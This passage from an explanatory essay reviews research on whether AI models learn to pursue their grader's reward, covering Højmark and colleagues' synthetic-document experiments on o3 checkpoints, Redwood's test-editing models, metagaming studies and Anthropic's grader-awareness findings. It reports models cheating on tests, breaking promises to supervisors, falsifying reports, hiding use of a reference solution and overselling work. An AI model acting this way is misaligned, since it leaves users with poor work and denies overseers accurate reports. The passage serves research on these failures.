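The two studies show that developers can teach a model to exploit its reward model, and that this trait can spread to behaviours that training never rewarded. They do not show that ordinary preference training produces the trait. Unlike developers who want a helpful assistant, Marks and colleagues told their model exactly which errors reward models make, and they produced the first examples by instructing it to maximise its score. They still consider the danger realistic, because a model that has learned about its grader's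 errors from other sources might acquire a goal that refers to the grader. Published research on sycophancy could supply some of that information.

The researchers also showed how hard it is to infer a model's goal from its behaviour. They trained the model to hide its goal, then asked four teams to investigate its odd habits. Three teams had access to the training data and found the documents. The fourth team could only talk to the model and had not found the cause after more than 70 hours of work. It could not rule out that someone had trained each habit directly.

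### Why one new belief is not enough

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, wanted to measure reward-seeking in models that nobody had deliberately taught to seek reward. They also used invented documents, but to change a model's beliefs without rewarding it for acting on them. The documents describe the preferences of four "authorities":

- The grader is an automatic OpenAI program that scores code during reinforcement learning.
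- The users are the worldwide community of programmers who work with AI coding assistants.
- OpenAI's leadership represents the developer.
- A fictional European law, the Digital Code Clarity Act, serves as a control that should matter little to a model writing a short program.

The preferences concern three choices of Python style: building lists with comprehensions or for-loops, putting text in single or double quotes, and catching errors or letting them stop the program. For each authority and each style, the researchers generated about 4,600 documents, or roughly ten million tokens. One is a fictional transcript of a staff meeting in which OpenAI's chief executive calls double quotes a commitment. The documents describe only what each authority likes. If they had shown AI models following those preferences, a model could have copied the behaviour regardless of who wanted it.

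Stating these preferences in the prompt would have taken far less effort. But a model might not believe that OpenAI's leadership has strong views on quotation marks, or it might recognise the statement as a test and do what it thinks the testers want to see.

Højmark and colleagues first tried changing one belief at a time, but the results were misleading. They took models they had trained to please a particular authority and used documents to teach each one a single authority's preference. The models changed their style by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. Their written reasoning showed why. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership had learned that a European regulation required comprehensions, so it concluded that the leadership would want its code to comply and wrote comprehensions. In a shorter account of the work, Højmark and colleagues add that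 documents about comprehensions might make any model write more of them, simply by mentioning them.

Their solution was to instil two opposing beliefs at once and then reverse them. One copy of the model learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops, while another copy learns the opposite. Both copies see equal amounts of text about each authority and about each style. The measure compares how often the two copies write comprehensions:

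$$\Delta_f = \operatorname{logit} R(G_f, U_{\neg f}) - \operatorname{logit} R(G_{\neg f}, U_f), \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $f$ is the style, in this case comprehensions, and $\neg f$ is its opposite. $G$ is the grader and $U$ is the users, with subscripts for the style each prefers. $R$ is the rate at which a copy uses $f$. If $k$ of a copy's $n$ answers contain comprehensions, the researchers set $R = (k+1)/(n+2)$ to avoid infinite values when a copy always or never uses comprehensions.

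Suppose each copy writes 300 programs. The copy that believes the grader rewards comprehensions uses them in 240, and the other copy in 120. The two rates are 241/302 and 121/302, so

$$\Delta_f = \ln\frac{241}{61} - \ln\frac{121}{181} \approx 1.374 - (-0.403) \approx 1.78$$

The change in beliefs multiplied the odds of a comprehension by about six. The table gives results for three imaginary models, again with 300 programs from each copy. A positive gap means the model followed the grader's wishes over the user's.

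| | Grader rewards comprehensions, users prefer loops | Grader rewards loops, users prefer comprehensions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards the grader | 80% comprehensions | 40% comprehensions | 1.78 |
| Leans towards users | 40% comprehensions | 80% comprehensions | −1.78 |
| Has a fixed habit | 80% comprehensions | 80% comprehensions | 0 |

A plain difference in percentages would shrink whenever a model already used one style nearly all the time. On this scale, the gap between 98% and 90% is 1.57, almost as large as the gap between 80% and 40%. A gap of zero is harder to interpret because the model might have a fixed habit, give the grader and users equal weight, or fail to recall the documents while coding.

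### Checking the method on models with a known aim

To test whether the measure detects a model's aim, Højmark and colleagues built three models that each aimed to please one authority. They put gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, in workspaces where the grader, the users and the leadership wanted different things. They told it whom to favour and kept the runs in which it did. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning to present that choice as its own wish, and trained it on the results.

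On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right authority for all three models. When the researchers set the grader's wishes against the users', the rate at which the grader-pleasing model used comprehensions differed by 81 percentage points between the two copies. The grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing models also gave the expected results on three other kinds of coding task.

The user-pleasing model, however, leaned slightly towards the grader on those three other kinds of task, although the researchers had trained it to favour users. They suggest that the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader and that OpenAI had trained it to put company policy above users' requests. They also say the user-pleasing model learned its aim least well of the three. When asked whom it tried to please, it named users 82% of the time, while the other two named their own targets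 99% and 94% of the time.

The user-pleasing model's actions fit that last explanation less well. Before it learned from the style documents, it followed users in 72% of new conflicts similar to its training, while the other two models followed their targets in 67% and 70%. Each figure comes from only 54 trials, but there is no sign in them that the user-pleasing model was worse at acting on its aim.

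This weak result concerns the comparison that matters most for whether models serve users or graders. A model built to please users can appear to lean slightly towards the grader, so a small gap in the grader's favour is poor evidence about any one model. Comparing two versions of a model is more informative, because any bias in the documents should affect both. The method worked by that standard, because the user-pleasing model had moved towards users on all four kinds of task compared with the original.

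The document training also weakened the trait it was meant to measure. Afterwards, the three models followed their intended authority in only 37–46% of the new conflicts, although they still favoured it over the other authorities.

### How the grader's influence grew in one training run

The main experiment used four checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in a single reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Højmark and colleagues trained 36 versions of each checkpoint, covering every pair of authorities, all three styles and both directions of preference, and tested them on 14 kinds of coding task.

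When the grader's wishes conflicted with users, the leadership or European law, the checkpoints often followed the grader, and on average they did so more as training went on. How much they favored one of the other authorities over another changed much less, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to anything they read about people's preferences.

The increase varied by task. In the comparison between grader and users, the researchers estimate at least a 95% probability that the gap grew for each of nine of the 14 kinds of task. The gap probably shrank on tasks that mixed coding with an ethical dilemma. The estimated probability that the average gap over all 14 grew rounds to 100%, but this accounts only for random variation in the models' answers, not for variation between repeated runs of the document training, which the researchers ran once for each setting. When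 they repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the rates stayed within six points of each other, though the five sets of documents overlapped heavily.

The later checkpoints might also have been better at remembering the documents. All four could state the grader's preference almost perfectly when asked, but the last mentioned the documents' contents more often while working. Among the longest fifth of reasoning traces on ten of the tasks, about 1% of the earliest checkpoint's and 11% of the last checkpoint's did so. The researchers therefore looked only at answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, and the gap still grew. However, that comparison had very little early data, because the filter kept at most 1.1% of the earliest checkpoint's answers on any of those ten tasks.

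In four of the original tests, when the models mentioned the documents, they almost always mentioned the grader and hardly ever users. A reward-seeker would be expected to do this, but coding tasks might also lead models that don't seek reward to mention graders more readily than users. Højmark and colleagues suggest setting the grader against Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely tied to coding, but they have not run this test.

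A simpler version of the experiment, which put the conflicting preferences in the prompt, did not show the increase. Both the earliest and the latest checkpoint leaned towards the grader, but the later one leaned no further and often leaned less. The researchers think the later checkpoint was more likely to suspect a test, and they found that it was also worse at following instructions. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers also reject the prompt-based result partly because they expected reward-seeking to increase, which is the hypothesis under test. The document method therefore has to be justified by its other checks, but the prompt-based method also identified the right authority when the researchers told a model whom to please.

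### Promises that depended on the grader

Coding style has no moral importance, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. The models then faced a programming task that they could finish only with a restricted file-editing tool. To get the necessary access, a model had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool.

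| Share of runs in which the model broke its promise | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | 24% | 9% |

Reversing the beliefs changed the early checkpoint's behaviour by 16 percentage points and the late checkpoint's by 78. In a second scenario, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a regulatory report, the effect was again small early in training and large later.

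The late checkpoint had broken promises at about the same rate before the document training, so the documents did not teach it to do so. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty led it to mostly keep its word, even though the leadership supposedly wanted the task finished. A developer who tested this version would see a trustworthy model, but its honesty would depend on a belief about the grader that might later change.

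Both sets of documents discuss honesty at length, which may have made the models more honest in general. On the early checkpoint, promise-breaking fell well below its original level with either set. A general increase in honesty does not explain why the difference between the two sets was so much larger for the late checkpoint. The experiment is less direct evidence about users, though, because it set the grader against the developer, and the model in the scenario broke its promise to a supervisor.

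### Models that had learned to cheat

Højmark and colleagues also tested versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks scored by unit tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. The researchers gave these models and the originals the same documents about coding style and compared how far each model's rate of using comprehensions shifted toward the grader's preference.

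| Shift in the grader's favour, in percentage points | Original | After learning to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, grader against users | 29 | 83 |
| gpt-oss-120b, average over all three rivals | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5, grader against users | 0 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.5, average over all three rivals | 2 | 15 |

A habit of editing test files cannot explain these changes, because the documents never mentioned that trick and it has nothing to do with a preference for comprehensions. Learning to cheat seems to have made gpt-oss-120b more responsive to whatever it believed graders wanted. The result also supports the method, since the researchers had not chosen how Redwood trained the models.

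The effect on Kimi K2.5 was far smaller, perhaps because the documents described OpenAI's grader and Kimi is another company's model. Redwood had also observed, without using this measure, that its version of Kimi developed reward-seeking more slowly and reasoned about it less openly. On the task with the broken promise, the effects on Kimi were small or even went against the grader's wishes, and were very uncertain.

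These models show what can happen when a developer rewards cheating until a model learns to do it reliably. Training with tests that are hard to cheat on might have a weaker effect, or none.

### From code graders to human raters

The tasks were mostly short, and the researchers found that models recalled the documents less reliably in more complex settings. They also had to revise the documents and the training procedure many times before the results became dependable, so if the method found no reward-seeking in another model, a poor set of documents might be the cause. All the evidence of an increase during a developer's own training comes from one run of one model, and vigji's later attempt to find the effect in Olmo 3 failed.

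The o3 checkpoints were also not the model that OpenAI released. Safety training might have made a later version care more about users and less about the grader. Højmark and colleagues worry that it might instead teach a reward-seeker that graders currently reward honesty. Both kinds of model would pass the same safety tests, but a developer might be able to tell them apart by changing what the model believes about the grader, as in the promise-breaking experiment.

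The grader in these experiments was a program, which is their largest difference from preference training. A coding model can often read or run the tests that decide its score, but a chat model cannot consult its rater. Højmark and colleagues chose coding partly because they expected reward-seeking to be strongest there. They suggest that a chat model trained with RLHF may instead pay most attention to what raters reward in conversation, though their results cannot show whether it does.

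The users' wishes in these experiments were also unusual, because the documents described the tastes of programmers in general. The person who asked for a program typically expressed no preference about loops or quotation marks, so a model that used the grader's favourite style was ignoring a supposed fashion among programmers rather than a request from the person it was helping. The model might have given that person more weight if they had asked for loops.

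The method could test human preference training more directly. Researchers could write documents in which paid raters prefer detailed answers and users prefer short ones, reverse the preferences in a second set, and compare checkpoints from an RLHF run. If later checkpoints favoured the raters' preferences over the users' by a growing margin, that would be much better evidence than any result about code graders that preference training teaches models to please raters. To separate pleasing raters from seeking reward, the documents could also describe a reward model that disagrees with the raters, as the story about the Oxford study did.

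### What the results mean for Turner's prediction

Alex Turner's 70% threshold applies to models that give up a task for a higher reward signal and act on that signal directly. The late checkpoint's 87% rate of promise-breaking does not fit this description, because the model gave up honesty to complete a task it could not complete any other way. In the coding-style experiments, it could satisfy the grader and still finish the program. It also never altered its score or deceived the grader.

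In separate tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of transcripts. Even if all of those actions had sacrificed the task, the rate would be below Turner's threshold. Redwood's models came closer to acting on the reward signal itself, because they edited the tests that determined their reward. But their training had repeatedly rewarded such edits, so they may have been following a habit.

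The o3 results weaken the broader expectation behind the prediction, that reinforcement learning will leave models mainly interested in things other than reward. In this run, a model that already responded to beliefs about its grader began responding to them more strongly, though no one had instructed it to seek reward. This doesn't show that reward was its main aim, because the experiments compared the grader with only three other authorities. They left out OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, which might have influenced the model more than any of those tested.

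Turner also expected any such behaviour to come from stories about AI in the pretraining text, not from reinforcement learning. All four checkpoints came from the same pretrained model, so pretraining alone cannot explain why the last one followed the grader more than the first. Reinforcement learning might still have strengthened an idea the model had learned from those stories.

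## Whether models behave differently when a task looks graded

METR, a research group that tests AI agents, could not meaningfully measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can complete, because the model cheated so often. Yet some programmers who use the model every day report that it practically never cheats on their work. Both observations can be right if the model pursues the score when a task resembles its training and otherwise helps the user.

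Anthropic's reports contain a similar contrast between tests and ordinary use. In September 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Models' behavior in use inside the company looked milder. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the model tried to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, and did so to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own. But a model that acted only to make the task look finished might behave the same way.

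These comparisons also mix different kinds of work. A cybersecurity test is harder than most office tasks, and a model usually works through it alone. To show that the appearance of grading affects behavior, researchers need evidence that models detect signs of grading and act differently when they do.

### Reasoning about the grader

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied how often models reason about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario in their prompt. They call this metagaming, after players of tabletop games who use knowledge from outside the game. A player might search a room, for example, only because the person running the game described it at length. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is being trained, tested or used for real work, and it can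 be wrong about what the grader wants. It might correctly guess that a test concerns alignment but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obeying every instruction, including dangerous ones.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined part of o3's reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training included no alignment tasks. On capability tests that share stayed at zero, but metagaming in the broader sense became more common on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning does not explain the rise, because in a scenario that tempted the model to falsify a log, metagaming grew steadily while its reasoning length hardly changed.

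The model did not reliably behave worse when it metagamed more. In another scenario, it could give a safety board a false copy of its survey answers. It reasoned about oversight more and more as training went on, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started. The researchers also found no sign that the model had taken on a villainous character, and it rarely succeeded in cheating on its training tasks.

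OpenAI then gave o3 further training, including safety training, before releasing it. The effect on metagaming differed greatly between tests.

| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1%, 58.3% | — |
| Questions where a high score blocks the model's release | 23.5%, 54.5% | 1.7%, 10.8% |
| Log with readings over the limit | 54.9%, 2.7% | 95.2%, 0.7% |

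The last row looks encouraging, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to keep honest records for good reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about graders. They warn that a model could get through safety training by working out what each exercise rewards, without considering what benefits the user or what the Model Spec requires.

In real use, models seldom write such reasoning down. Reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of recent internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of the assistant's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The two figures come from different models and count different things, so they do not show that metagaming is more common in ChatGPT.

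When o3 misbehaved, its written reasoning did not directly show why. Schoen and Nitishinskaya regard metagaming as useful for many purposes and not harmful in itself. They think it may be hard to tell whether a model that reasons this way values reward as an end or as a means.

The concept is also imprecise, because what lies "outside the scenario" depends on what the writer of the prompt had in mind. If a manager asks for a report and plans to check it against a list, the manager may want the writer to focus on the subject and ignore the list. Another manager would be pleased if the writer guessed what was on it, because the list describes a good report. A model can't work out which manager it has without thinking about the manager, and that may already count as metagaming. Schoen has conceded in discussion that the definition is loose, but points to clearer cases, such as a model that decides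 not to cheat because an unmentioned monitor might be watching. The user of that model gets honest work, but might not if the model concludes that nobody is checking.

### Grader awareness inside Claude models

Schoen and Nitishinskaya's figures depend on what models write. Anthropic has also looked for signs of graders in models' internal activity.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 gives clear examples from early in training of the model reasoning about a grader while operating a computer through its screen. The prompts did not mention a grader, although the bare machine, with one usable application and very wordy instructions, hinted at one. In one case, a user asked the model to schedule a lesson for a date that had already passed according to the computer's clock. The model wondered whether the grader's clock showed an earlier date and how it might satisfy that grader,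 when it could have asked the user what to do. Anthropic concluded that the model, at this stage, prioritized appearing to succeed over actually succeeding. It saw no clear instances of such reasoning in the finished model, which made fewer misleading claims about its work than earlier models had.

To find reasoning that the model did not write down, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which turns a model's internal activity at one token into a short text description. The researchers sampled fifty tokens from each of tens of thousands of training episodes, and another model judged the descriptions. In about 5% of episodes, the descriptions showed signs that the model was aware of a grader, though neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned one. In 0.5% of all episodes, including some whose prompts did mention grading, the model seemed to adapt its behaviour to game the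 grader. The descriptions sometimes contain false details, and Anthropic does not treat these percentages as precise. They still suggest that counts based on written reasoning are too low.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, one model released with different safeguards, reports a closer study. Anthropic examined a somewhat different version of that model on coding tasks from its training, comparing tasks where it could more easily exploit an AI judge with tasks where that risk was lower. The model showed awareness of graders much more often on the riskier tasks, and there the awareness grew as training went on. Usually the model only registered that someone would grade the work. When it also considered how its actions would look to the grader, it was almost always working on a riskier task.

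In one transcript, the model found a reference solution in a project's history, which the task did not forbid it from using. The model matched its work to the solution and did not mention this in its report to the user. A tool that describes the model's internal activity in words described it as reasoning that the work had to look like good engineering practice, not just like matching the grader.

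Anthropic then tested whether awareness of graders changes what the model does. The researchers compared the model's internal activity on a short text about an assistant writing code with its activity on similar texts, which added that the assistant would be graded or was exploiting an AI judge. They used the difference to define a direction in the model's internal activity, then weakened activity along it while the model worked on risky tasks. The model less often presented minor decisions as judgement calls, advertised its own good conduct, or announced that it had followed the user's instructions. The reward for behaviour on those tasks also fell. The researchers did not measure other effects, but they noticed little change in the substance of the solutions and no serious rise in misbehaviour.

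These graders judged how the model behaved and presented its work, so the setting is closer to preference training than unit tests are, though the judges were AI models. The result suggests that the model writes some of its user-facing text for a judge. Another possible explanation is that the model associates this showy style with pandering to AI judges, perhaps because people on the internet have made that connection. Weakening the idea of pandering could then reduce the style even if the model had no belief about a grader in that episode.

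Suspecting a safety test may have a different effect from expecting a grade. When Anthropic weakened Opus 4.8's representations of being evaluated, the model more often deceived people without prompting and left out important information. In its reasoning, it frequently identified a problem that it did not mention in its final answer. This evidence is tentative because the intervention also made the output worse in general, and steering along most directions with no relevant meaning had smaller effects of the same kind. The researchers used much gentler steering on Mythos 5, and only one of three directions had a clear effect.

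If the Opus result is right, a model is more forthcoming when it suspects a safety test, but tries harder to look good when it expects its code to be graded. A task that looks like a test could therefore lead the model to treat the user better or worse, depending on which kind of test the model takes it to be.

### Habits and the pursuit of a score

Ordinary use is also evidence about what models have learned. Much of the work people give models has no score. When a programmer discusses the design of a system with a model, there is no answer key, and looking for one would waste time and money. Programmers report that current models discuss the design instead, often very well. Programmers can check the advice, because software built on bad advice tends to break or annoy its users.

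Such reports count against the idea that reinforcement learning has produced models that pursue a score in every situation. They are weaker evidence that models want to help, because they are anecdotal, users can miss faults, and a model that wanted only to please programmers would also give advice that worked. The reports do show that skill learned on graded tasks can carry over to ungraded ones without much of the score-chasing that training rewarded. Similarly, people who leave school keep what they learned but mostly stop trying to guess the marking scheme.

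Some traces of training remain, though. Some are reflexes, or trained habits, while others could be flexible pursuit of reward, as in Carlsmith's reward-on-the-episode seeker. Suppose training always rewarded a model for starting a job with a certain command. A model with a reflex will keep typing the command on machines where the command has no effect, whereas a model that flexibly pursues reward will see it fail and try something else.

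Claude Fable 5's habits of style help distinguish a reflex from an attempt to please. Some users have told the model that a certain flourish does not work on them. The model can explain accurately why it fails, but then uses it again. A model trying to please the user would stop. So would one trying to satisfy a judge that looked for signs of a contented user, because the judge could read the complaint in the conversation. The repetition is therefore better explained as a reflex.

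The reflex may have begun with someone's theory about users. A developer might believe that people trust an assistant more if it points out its own judgement calls, and might instruct an AI judge to reward answers that do so. The judge checks for the phrases but not for whether anyone trusts the assistant more, so training would reward the phrases even if real readers disliked them. The user assumed in the judge's instructions can be quite unlike the person who later reads the answer. Human raters can pass on the same kind of mistake. InstructGPT's hedging about the pumpkin, for example, may have come from an instruction to reward humility.

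Anthropic's steering results only partly fit the view that these phrases are a reflex. If weakening the model's representation of grading makes the phrases rarer, they depend to some extent on that representation. But they might still be a reflex, triggered when the model recognises the type of task on which they used to earn reward, without it working out what this particular judge wants. Reflex and pursuit also differ in degree, because more varied training can make a reflex sensitive to more features of a situation, until it is hard to distinguish from pursuit.

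### What people see in ordinary work

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research describes models that do less than they were asked, oversell the results and sometimes cheat. Greenblatt found that cheating became more likely as more AI labour went into a task. With Claude Opus 4.6, laziness and overselling tended to appear after roughly 500,000 to 700,000 tokens of work. Greenblatt often leaves agents to run unattended for long periods on very hard projects, and expects people who work closely with a model on typical programming tasks to see fewer of these problems.

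On the reflex account, the faults Greenblatt complains about resemble Fable's flourishes. They persist even though the user plainly dislikes them, and a model can agree that it should stop and then carry on. But Greenblatt also noticed that models became much more responsive when a human user even hinted that something needed doing. This is hard to explain with a completely fixed habit, and it suggests that the presence of a person makes a difference.

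Schoen's experience is closer to Greenblatt's. In discussion, Schoen has argued that models cheat fairly regularly in everyday coding, and that findings from several models now contradict the view that training leaves only habits. Schoen thinks the contrastive-belief experiments show models adapting to what they believe the grader wants. Defenders of the reflex account accept that models do this on some tasks, and claim only that most of the faults people meet in daily use are reflexes. Schoen finds a modest version of that claim reasonable, in which how strongly models pursue reward depends on context, and they pursue it less in deployment.

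The remaining, narrower disagreement is about how much of the trouble in ordinary use is pursuit and what makes a model switch. Dividing tasks into graded and ungraded ones may be a mistake. Schoen believes that AI companies routinely train models with AI judges that apply criteria written by other models, even on work as open-ended as software design. If so, models could have learned their good behaviour with users from graded training as well. When the request is realistic and the criteria are many and hard to guess, doing sensible work may be the easiest way to score well. The important distinction would then be whether a model can guess and exploit a grader's criteria or can meet them only by doing the job.

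### A fault for each kind of training

Another proposal is that each kind of training leaves its own characteristic fault. The last column gives the examples that support it.

| What the training rewards | Expected fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating human text | Human vices | Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 urged a journalist to leave his wife |
| Human approval | Flattery | The withdrawn GPT-4o update |
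| Passing an automatic check | Meeting the letter of the task by almost any means | Models that broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests |
| An AI judge's approval | Making poor work look finished | The overselling that Greenblatt describes |

A model that has gone through several kinds of training might infer from the context which kind it faces, and show the fault that kind encourages. It might look for loopholes when a task comes with unit tests, and polish its final report when it expects a judge to read it. If these faults were separate, experiments with unit tests would be weak evidence of what models learn from human raters.

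The evidence does not support the table's neat division. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, a reward model fitted to human judgments led a model to make wrong answers more convincing, a fault the table assigns to AI judges. People and AI judges often work from similar written criteria, so the same trick can succeed with both. Faults can also pass from one kind of training to another. A new model trained to imitate transcripts in which an older one exploited its tests can learn to exploit tests by imitation alone. The Anthropic model that learned to cheat on coding tasks later misbehaved in situations unrelated to code.

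People also noticed these examples first and then matched them to a kind of training, though the companies had not published full details of how they trained the models. The GPT-4o case has the best support, because OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' clicks. For the others, the proposed link to training is a reasonable guess.

### An ordinary task presented as a test

One way to compare these views is to give a model the same job in two forms. In one version, a user explains in a conversation what a slow program is for and asks for help making it faster. In the other, the model gets a target time, a set of tests and a definition of "done", with no sign of a person. The code is identical, and a real person needs the result in both versions. The tests have a loophole that lets a program meet the target by storing the answers to the test cases.

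| View | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The model pursues a score when a task looks graded | It uses the loophole far more often in the test version |
| The model pursues reward everywhere | It uses the loophole in both versions if it expects the trick to score well |
| The model runs on reflexes | Its usual habits appear in both versions, apart from any that the wording sets off |
| Each kind of training leaves its own fault | It uses the loophole in the test version and flatters or oversells in the conversation |
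| A helpful character carries over | It speeds up the program properly in both, or admits that it can't |
| Long, hard, unattended work causes the trouble | The two versions come out alike if length, difficulty and supervision are the same |

In the closest experiment to this, Anthropic went in the opposite direction and made coding prompts from training look more like real use. It rewrote the user's messages to sound more realistic and added parts of the software in which deployed models work. The model then showed less of the three habits of presentation, and its training reward fell. How a task looks therefore affects the model's behaviour. But its apparent awareness of graders, as measured by the tool that describes internal activity, fell only modestly, and by less than its behaviour changed. That counts against a simple account in which the model first recognises a grader and then performs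 for it. In transcripts of real coding work inside the company, awareness of graders was low.

The experiment did not test the main prediction, because it measured how politely the models responded rather than whether they exploited loopholes. It also changed the user's words and the surrounding software together, so it is unclear which change mattered.

An experiment by Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggests that telling a model it is being tested is not enough to make it reason more about the evaluation. They gave the model two versions of a set of questions and told it in both that it was being evaluated. In one version, a score above a threshold would block the model's release, and in the other, a score below it would. During o3's training, reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly only in the first version, where the model had a reason to do badly on purpose. Since the model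 knew about the test in both versions, the difference must have come from the consequences of the score.

In an informal test, one programmer gave Claude models a task together with a score from an AI judge, and found that they fixed on the score and exploited every weakness in how the judge calculated it. When the programmer instead gave them the judge's criteria as a description of what was wanted, the results were much closer to the intention, though perhaps slightly worse by the judge's measure. This was not a controlled study, but it kept the task and the criteria the same and removed only the running score, which is roughly what a proper experiment would have to do.

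A proper experiment would also have to separate how a task looks from the conditions that usually come with it. Tests tend to be difficult, and models tend to work on them for a long time uninterrupted. Greenblatt sees cheating on projects that share these features but aren't tests. A model may also cheat mainly when it has run out of honest ideas. Researchers could vary these conditions one at a time by giving a model easy and hard jobs, with and without a person checking in, and presenting each job both as a conversation and as a test. If the test format still increased cheating on easy jobs with a person checking in, apparent grading would be the likely cause.

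A version of this experiment for preference training could take real requests for advice and present half of them as rating jobs, with a note that someone will compare the answer with another model's. Because the user's need would be the same in either format, a model that had learned to help users should give the same advice in both. If it had instead learned to win comparisons when it expects one, its answers to the rating jobs might be longer, more confident or more flattering. An extreme version of this is certainly possible, because the small open model that Khursheed and colleagues rewarded for obeying self-described graders learned to treat them quite differently from everyone else. Researchers have yet to test whether models learn anything similar from ordinary raters, who never identify themselves.
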